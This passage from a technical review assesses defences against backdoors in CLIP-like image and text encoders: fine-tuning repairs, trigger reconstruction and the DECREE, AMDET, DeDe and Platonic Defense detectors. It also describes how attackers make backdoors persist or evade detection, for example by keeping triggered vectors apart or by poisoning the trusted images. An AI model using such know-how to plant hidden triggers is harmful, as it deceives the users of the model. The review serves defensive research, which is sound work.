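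On the larger ViT-B/32 encoder, the striped patch still succeeded 50.1% of the time after PAR, compared with 86.8% after CleanCLIP. PAR reduced the triangle trigger's success rate in classification from 99.7% to 15.9%. But the triangle backdoor remained strong in caption retrieval, where the target still appeared among the five best matches for a picture in 91.5% of cases.

### Repair with synthetic pictures

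Because 250,000 trusted pairs are hard to collect, Singh and colleagues also tried synthetic pairs, using a text-to-image model to generate pictures from captions. For the striped patch on ViT-B/32, fine-tuning on real pairs left an attack success rate of 50.1%. Synthetic pairs reduced this to 15.9% with 250,000 pairs and 3.7% with 500,000.

However, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.8% to 50.0% with 250,000 synthetic pairs and to 48.0% with 500,000, compared with 54.4% with real pairs. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the difference between generated and real pictures. The synthetic pictures may have acted like stronger fine-tuning, changing the model more and so removing more of both the backdoor and the accuracy. The loss depends on the task, as caption retrieval fell only from 72.5% to 71.0% with the smaller synthetic set, a slightly better result than with real pairs.

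### Choosing which pairs to fine-tune on

EftCLIP, introduced in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025), keeps CleanCLIP's fine-tuning set-up but selects which pairs to fine-tune on. It checks CLIP's output against FastSAM, a separate model that outlines objects in a picture. If CLIP lists an umbrella among the objects it recognises but FastSAM can't find one, "umbrella" becomes a suspected backdoor target. EftCLIP then selects more clean pairs from the classes that appear in the suspicious pictures.

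For OpenAI's model, EftCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 94.6% to 13.9% and accuracy from 58.4% to 58.2%. Hossain and colleagues compare this with 17.0% and 57.0% for CleanCLIP. Bansal and colleagues had published the same CleanCLIP figures for a different target class, using a learning rate of 1 millionth. EftCLIP's stated learning rate is 10 millionths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the pairs. Against WaNet on the smaller model, EftCLIP left a success rate of 12.3%, much higher than the 0.1% that Bansal and colleagues reported.

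Although the method is called "efficient fine-tuning", it used as many pairs as CleanCLIP. Its search also needs suspicious pictures, which someone with only the finished model and clean pictures does not have. In the tests where the search recognised 87% to 90% of the triggered pictures, Hossain and colleagues had pasted the trigger on 500 or 1,000 images themselves.

### Training on the changes that disturb the encoder most

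Other defences reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it, as SSL-Cleanse does for image-only encoders. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies this to CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text inputs for a particular task. Fine-tuning on labelled pictures with the reconstructed trigger brought attack success below 10%. But reconstruction can go wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, InverTune wrongly identified the attack's target as "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the attack still succeeded 55.7% of the time.

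Wang and colleagues' method, GARD, does not require guessing the target or the trigger. For each clean picture, it searches for the faint change to the whole image that moves the feature vector furthest, and separately for the most disruptive 32 × 32-pixel patch. It then trains the encoder to give both altered pictures the same vector as the original, while the caption loss preserves the match with text. Both kinds of change are necessary. When training omitted the patches, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and when it omitted the faint changes, an attack that alters the whole image succeeded 36.6% of the time.

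With 20,000 clean images and a learning rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, GARD cut the success rates of six attacks to below 1% on both ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. CleanCLIP used 500,000 image-text pairs at the same learning rate, but BadCLIP still succeeded 77.5% of the time on ViT-B/32. PAR reduced that to 19.6%, although Wang and colleagues started it at a tenth of the learning rate used in the original PAR paper. GARD was also the fastest, taking 43 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 148 for PAR and 215 for CleanCLIP.

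GARD's accuracy is inflated because it trains on labelled ImageNet pictures and is tested on the same classes. On the model with the BadCLIP backdoor, fine-tuning on those pictures with the caption loss alone raised accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7%. GARD reached only 61.0%, so the defence lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points relative to fine-tuning without it. Caption retrieval gives a fairer comparison. When trained on 20,000 ordinary image-text pairs, GARD lost an average of 3.8 points on retrieval across the six attacks, compared with 3.4 for PAR and 1.6 for CleanCLIP.

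The trusted images must be almost perfectly clean. When Wang and colleagues added a single triggered image with the target label to the 20,000 trusted images, BadCLIP's success rate after repair rose from 0.8% to 19.0%. It reached 68.7% with two such images and 98.8% with twenty. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so a developer could not have detected the surviving backdoor from it.

### BadCLIP++ and backdoors that persist

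In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive fine-tuning. They report a success rate of 99.99% with 0.3% of the data poisoned, and more than 99.90% after each of nineteen defences, with a drop in clean accuracy below 0.8%. The defences include detectors and methods that act during pre-training. The fine-tuning methods in their overview of the field include ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP, but not PAR.

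In one scenario, the attacker controls the training, as in BadEncoder, and can steer the model towards a state that resists later changes. The result is therefore most relevant to models downloaded from untrusted sources, which are also the models that most need repair.

Liang and colleagues also claim to prove that the backdoor persists, but they describe the result as an upper bound on attack success that does not increase, which wouldn't prevent the success rate from falling. They argue that, close to the poisoned weights, training steps on clean data point in a similar direction to those that strengthen the backdoor. That would explain why gentle fine-tuning fails, and it would favour methods such as PAR that push the model further from those weights.

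The strength of the repairs matters here too. If the drop of less than 0.8% is the accuracy lost through the defences, those defences changed the model much less than the settings that worked for Singh and colleagues. The original BadCLIP paper reported that CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 89.6%, with an accuracy of 54.0%. Singh and colleagues' settings reduced the success rate to 40.1% on the same poisoned model, with an accuracy of 53.8%.

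## Leaving the encoder as it is and detecting the backdoor: DECREE, DeDe and the Platonic Defense

Repairing an encoder usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, even if it never had a backdoor. A user can instead leave the encoder unchanged and test it, or test each picture it processes. The encoder keeps its accuracy, but the tests raise false alarms, take time and sometimes require other encoders. DECREE tests a small encoder in under half a minute and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. DeDe tests single pictures and wrongly flagged up to 28% of clean ones, depending on the attack and the pictures used to train DeDe. The Platonic Defense compares the suspect encoder with two trusted ones and can also correct its output.

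Most of the evidence for these methods comes from backdoors planted by an attacker who controlled training. Far fewer tests have used backdoors that come only from poisoned training data, and some of those results are poor.

### DECREE: searching for an unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor in an encoder if the classifier built on it doesn't include the attacker's target class, as Feng, Tao and colleagues show in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. The method looks for a class that a very small trigger can make the classifier predict. They planted a backdoor for the digit one in an encoder and built several classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave the classifier of house numbers an anomaly score of 2.18, above the alarm level of 2, but the classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49.

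DECREE, a method from 2023, needs no classes or labels. It works because a strongly backdoored encoder gives nearly the same feature vector to every picture with the trigger. In one such encoder, the average cosine similarity between random pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

As in SSL-Cleanse, a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ describe the trigger, so a picture $x$ becomes $x' = (1-m)x + mt$. For an encoder $f$ and a batch of $N$ pictures, DECREE looks for

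$$\min \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. (The published formula uses $m$ for the part of the picture that stays visible, which would make the search prefer the largest trigger. This is presumably a slip.)

A pattern that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical, so every encoder has some trigger that meets the condition. DECREE therefore divides the trigger's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. In a 32 × 32 pixel picture, DECREE would flag the encoder for a trigger that fully covers 60 pixels, which scores about 0.06, but not for one that fully covers 150 pixels, which scores about 0.15.

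The search needs some unlabelled images, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data. Images from STL10 worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10. A scan of a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 took 15 to 20 seconds.

### What DECREE finds and misses

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. The three it missed came from an attack on CLIP that uses several different sentences to describe the target, which probably leaves the triggered pictures less tightly grouped. Both false alarms were among the 30 clean ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

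The overall false alarm rate of 1.8% is low, but wrong rejections can still outnumber correct ones if backdoors are rare. If one published encoder in a hundred has a backdoor, a user who scans 1,000 encoders will correctly reject about 10 and wrongly reject about 18.

The backdoors in this test were also easy to find. Feng and colleagues planted 297 of them with BadEncoder, which changes the encoder's weights directly, and kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. They planted the other 36 with Carlini and Terzis's attack, which works through captions.

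DECREE was tested against three attacks that poison the training data of image encoders. It could detect CorruptEncoder when the backdoor was strong, but it could fail against SSL-Backdoor and against CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole picture. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, it also did worse than guessing at detecting Noisy Alignment's backdoors.

An attacker who controls the training can evade DECREE. When Feng and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder to keep the vectors of triggered pictures apart, the smallest trigger DECREE found scored 0.14 and the encoder passed. The attack's success rate on STL10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which they count as a sign of robustness, but a backdoor that succeeds that often is still dangerous.

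### AMDET: scanning text encoders for trigger words

DECREE looks only for triggers in pictures. An attacker can also backdoor a text encoder so that it gives every text containing a chosen trigger word nearly the same vector. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, which scans text encoders for such backdoors.

A text encoder splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. When a trigger is present, the other tokens' vectors get most of their information from it and become alike. The average similarity between the tokens' vectors is then typically around 0.8.

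DECREE can adjust a picture's pixels gradually, but there is nothing halfway between two words. AMDET therefore searches for the vector $v$ of an imaginary word and inserts it at the start of each text. The search lowers

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -A(v) + \lambda D(v) + \gamma R(v)$$

Here $A$ is the similarity between the tokens' vectors once $v$ is in the text, and $D$ is the similarity between the encoder's outputs with and without $v$. The term $R$ compares the suspect encoder's output with that of a trusted model, called the anchor, when both receive the text with $v$. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants. So the search favours a word that overrides the rest of the text in the suspect encoder but not in the anchor.

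Wang and colleagues found that even OpenAI's official CLIP model responds to some imaginary words as if it had a backdoor. To tell these from planted backdoors, AMDET measures the curvature of the loss around $v$. For a planted backdoor, the loss tends to form a smooth bowl with $v$ at the bottom, while in a clean model its shape is irregular. AMDET raises an alarm only if at least 80% of the measured curvatures are positive, as they would be in a bowl.

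In a test on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET averaged 88.9% recall and 91.9% precision. For CLIP and LongCLIP, a version for longer texts, the figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of clean models. For SigLIP, a similar model with a different loss function, it raised no false alarms but missed 21% of the backdoors. In a further test on CLIP with apparently the same settings, precision was only 75.7%. If that test also used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET wrongly flagged almost a third of the clean ones.

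AMDET handles a kind of trigger that DECREE can't, and is harder to evade. When attackers trained their models to keep the tokens' vectors apart, it still found at least 96% of the backdoors. However, a scan takes more than five minutes, and without the anchor AMDET found no backdoors. A user with a modified copy of CLIP can use the official model as the anchor, but a newly trained encoder may have no trusted earlier version. Wang and colleagues also assume an attacker who can change the loss function, so their results cover tampered training, not attacks that only poison captions.

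### DeDe: rebuilding the picture from its feature vector

DECREE and AMDET give one verdict on a whole encoder. DeDe instead checks each picture, including those that users submit after the encoder is in service. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, train a decoder that tries to reverse the encoder's work:

1. Run unlabelled pictures through the suspect encoder.
2. Hide 90% of each picture.
3. Train the decoder to rebuild the picture from its feature vector and the visible pieces.
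4. For each new picture, hide 99% and rebuild it.
5. Flag the picture if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

Suppose a picture of a cat contains a trigger that makes the encoder place it among aeroplanes. The decoder receives the vector of an aeroplane and a few pieces of a cat, so the picture it produces doesn't resemble either one well. Hiding more of the picture in the fourth step forces the decoder to rely on the vector. DeDe measures the squared difference between the original picture and the reconstruction, and sets the threshold at 1.5 times the average error during training. If that average is 0.02, the threshold is 0.03, so a picture with an error of 0.025 passes and one with an error of 0.08 does not.

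Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on five attacks. The first two result columns below come from a test in which half the pictures had the trigger. For the other columns, 1% of the data used to train a downstream classifier had the trigger, and DeDe filtered both that data and the test pictures. All figures are percentages, and each arrow goes from the result without DeDe to the result with it.

| Attack | Triggers found | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
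|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1 | 6.9 | 100 → 1.3 | 86.3 → 86.5 |
| DRUPE | 97.6 | 2.4 | 100 → 2.1 | 85.6 → 85.9 |
| CTRL | 87.2 | 12.8 | 95.4 → 4.8 | 73.9 → 72.2 |
| Patch on CLIP | 100 | 0 | 100 → 0 | 79.4 → 79.7 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0 | 14.9 | 98.3 → 30.5 | 82.8 → 81.6 |

Among attacks on the weights, DeDe did best against DRUPE, the one DECREE detects worst. DRUPE spreads the vectors of triggered pictures among those of the target class, so DECREE has no dense group to find, but the triggered pictures still don't match their vectors.

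In every row, the share of triggers missed almost equals the share of clean pictures flagged. Hou and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen the threshold for these columns after seeing the results, at the point where the two error rates are equal. A user can't do this without knowing which pictures have the trigger. The rule of 1.5 times the training error might give quite different rates, because rebuilding a picture is harder with 99% of it hidden than with 90%.

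They also changed DeDe's settings for CTRL, hiding 75% of each training picture instead of 90% and adding pictures of random noise. They did this because CTRL's triggered pictures had unusual vectors, which a defender who doesn't know the attack would have no reason to expect.

CTRL and the patch attack on CLIP normally work through poisoned data, although Hou and colleagues carried out the patch attack on a model that was already trained. The other three attacks require control over the training. DeDe did much worse when Chen and colleagues later tested it against Noisy Alignment, another attack that uses poisoned data. It missed about half of the triggered pictures on ImageNet-100.

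### What false alarms cost

The accuracy figures in the table hardly reflect the false alarms, probably because Hou and colleagues did not count rejected clean pictures as errors. But a rejection is as useless as a wrong answer to the person who submitted the picture. If a service rejects 12.8% of clean pictures and classifies 72.2% of the rest correctly, only 63% of clean pictures get a correct answer. By this measure, DeDe lowers accuracy by about 11 points with CTRL, more than twice the loss from localised cropping in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

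Triggers are also likely to be much rarer in practice than in a test where half the pictures have one. Suppose one picture in a thousand has CTRL's trigger. Out of 10,000 pictures, DeDe would flag about 9 triggered ones and 1,280 clean ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and someone checking them by hand couldn't see CTRL's trigger.

Training DeDe's decoder on pictures from STL10 instead of the dataset used to plant the backdoor made little difference for most attacks. For BadCLIP, however, detection fell from 85.0% to 72.1% and false alarms rose from 14.9% to 27.9%.

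A service could avoid rejecting pictures if it could correct their vectors. *The Platonic Defense*, a paper from June 2026, tries this with DeDe by adjusting a suspect vector until the decoder rebuilds the picture better. In one test, this lowered BadEncoder's success rate from 100% to 37.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 55.2%. At every setting, at most 0.2% of the triggered pictures ended up in their correct class. DeDe can detect that a vector is wrong, but its decoder gives little information about the correct vector.

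### The Platonic Defense: comparing the encoder with trusted ones

The Platonic Defense gets this information from other encoders. Large encoders trained separately tend to place the same pictures close together, even if their feature vectors are quite different. If trusted encoders place a picture among cats and the suspect encoder places it among aeroplanes, something is probably wrong with the suspect encoder. In the main tests, the trusted encoders, called references, were DINOv2, Meta's image encoder, and the image half of SigLIP2, a newer version of Google's SigLIP.

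A separate network first translates the vectors into a common form. Let $c_k$ be the cosine similarity between the translated vectors of the suspect encoder and reference $k$. With $K$ references, the energy is

$$E = -\left(\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k + \beta\right)$$

where training sets the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A high energy means that the encoders disagree. The network learns from clean, unlabelled pictures to give low energy to vectors of the same picture and high energy to combinations from different pictures, so it needs no examples of triggers. If $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -5$, an average similarity of 0.9 gives an energy of −4, and the network puts the probability of a match at $1/(1+e^{E})$, or 98%. A similarity of 0.1 gives an energy of 4 and a probability of 2%.

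Correcting a vector requires a second network, the denoiser. Its training adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to the suspect encoder's vector for a clean picture. The denoiser then has to recover the original vector from the noisy one and the references' vectors. Let $z$ be a vector in need of correction and $D(z)$ the denoiser's estimate. The direction of the correction is

$$\frac{D(z) - z}{\sigma^2}$$

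For a vector $z = (5, 0)$, an estimate of $(1, 2)$ and $\sigma = 2$, this is $(-1, 0.5)$, which points from $z$ towards the estimate. The defence repeats the correction over 20 steps as $\sigma$ falls.

### What the guarantee covers

*The Platonic Defense* also proves that disagreement should be detectable if the encoders have enough in common. Let $S$ be the suspect encoder's vector and $R$ the references' vectors. The proof uses an ideal energy, $E^* = -\ln p(S \mid R)$, which is high when $S$ is improbable given $R$. (A term that depends only on $R$ can be added without changing the result.) Comparing the average energy of mismatched and matched vectors gives

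$$\text{average } E^*_{\text{mismatched}} - \text{average } E^*_{\text{matched}} \;\geq\; I(S;R)$$

where $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the references' vectors reveal about the suspect's. If the encoders had nothing in common, it would be zero and the proof would promise nothing.

A second result limits the errors. If the two averages differ by $\gamma$ and the threshold lies halfway between them, the shares of missed mismatches and of false alarms are each at most

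$$e^{-\gamma^2/(8\kappa^2)}$$

where $\kappa$ describes how widely the energies vary around their averages. With $\gamma = 6$ and $\kappa = 1$, the limit is about 1%. The paper notes that the result always holds with $\kappa = (b-a)/2$ if the energy stays between two values $a$ and $b$. But $\gamma$ can't exceed $b-a$, so with this $\kappa$ the limit never falls below $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%. A useful guarantee would need evidence that the energies vary much less.

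The proof also covers only random mismatches. It pairs the references' vectors with the suspect encoder's vector for an unrelated picture chosen at random, whereas an attacker chooses where the encoder maps triggered pictures. A trigger that makes the encoder confuse wolves with huskies would produce a much smaller mismatch than a random pairing, and the proof doesn't establish whether the defence would detect it.

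### Accuracy after correction

The main tests covered seven attacks on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and two on CLIP. On DINO, correction lowered the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, to 77.5%. After correction, neither attack on CLIP succeeded, and accuracy was 64.0% on clean pictures and 54.8% on triggered ones.

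The Noisy Alignment attack was harder to stop and still succeeded 18.2% of the time. Training the detector and the denoiser together reduced this to 4.2%, but also lowered accuracy on triggered pictures in the patch attack on CLIP from 55.4% to 51.4%.

As a detector, the defence had an average AUC of 0.94 for the attacks on DINO and 0.95 for those on CLIP. The paper gives no false alarm rates. DeDe flagged 14.9% of clean pictures in the BadCLIP test with an AUC of 0.925, so an AUC of 0.94 doesn't rule out a similar false alarm rate. A user who corrects every vector doesn't need a threshold, but has to run both references and the denoiser on every picture. Even a ten-step correction takes 36 passes through the denoiser. Two steps were enough for the patch attack on CLIP, but with Noisy Alignment, accuracy on triggered pictures was only 11.2% after two steps.

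The seven attacks on DINO included SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, CorruptEncoder and BLTO, which normally rely on poisoned data alone. Here, the researchers trained a finished encoder further on poisoned pictures, with an additional loss to preserve its normal behaviour. This helps explain the average success rate of 99.2%, far above what most of these attacks achieve in independent tests. A backdoor from poisoned pre-training data might move a picture's vector less, which would make the disagreement with the references harder to notice.

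### Why keep the suspect encoder

Someone with two trusted reference encoders could use one of them instead of the suspect one. The suspect encoder places triggered pictures among those of the target class, so most of the information needed to classify them correctly after correction must come from the references. In the tests, the suspects were older models than the references. Running all three encoders also takes longer than running one reference alone.

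The defence makes more sense for a user who has built many classifiers on the suspect encoder and would otherwise have to retrain them. It might also help with an encoder for specialised images such as medical scans, if the references still recognise enough to detect gross errors. But the main tests used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which suit the references well.

The references could also have backdoors. *The Platonic Defense* tests this by adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two references and letting the attacker compromise some of the four. The results are in per cent.

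| Compromised references | Accuracy on triggered pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0 |
| One, but not SigLIP2 | 58.9–59.9 | 0 |
| SigLIP2 alone | 32.4 | 25.7 |
| Two, but not SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8 | 0–0.5 |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3 | 46.2–78.2 |
| Three, but not SigLIP2 | 34.3 | 3.9 |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4 | 67.9–96.0 |
| All four | 0 | 100 |

The correction depends heavily on SigLIP2, so using more references adds less safety than their number suggests. Compromising SigLIP2 alone let the attack succeed about a quarter of the time. The attack rarely succeeded when SigLIP2 was intact, even with the other three references compromised.

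The same poisoned image from the web may end up in the training data of several encoders, although it won't necessarily affect all of them. A poisoned caption can mislead models trained on captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP2, but not DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Results for the CTRL and SSL-Backdoor attacks also vary widely between training methods. A user can reduce the risk by choosing reference encoders with different training data and methods.

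Accidental backdoors may be harder to detect this way. If the suspect encoder and the references all learned from duplicates like the birthday cake pictures that Huang and colleagues found, they could make the same mistake, and the energy would stay low.
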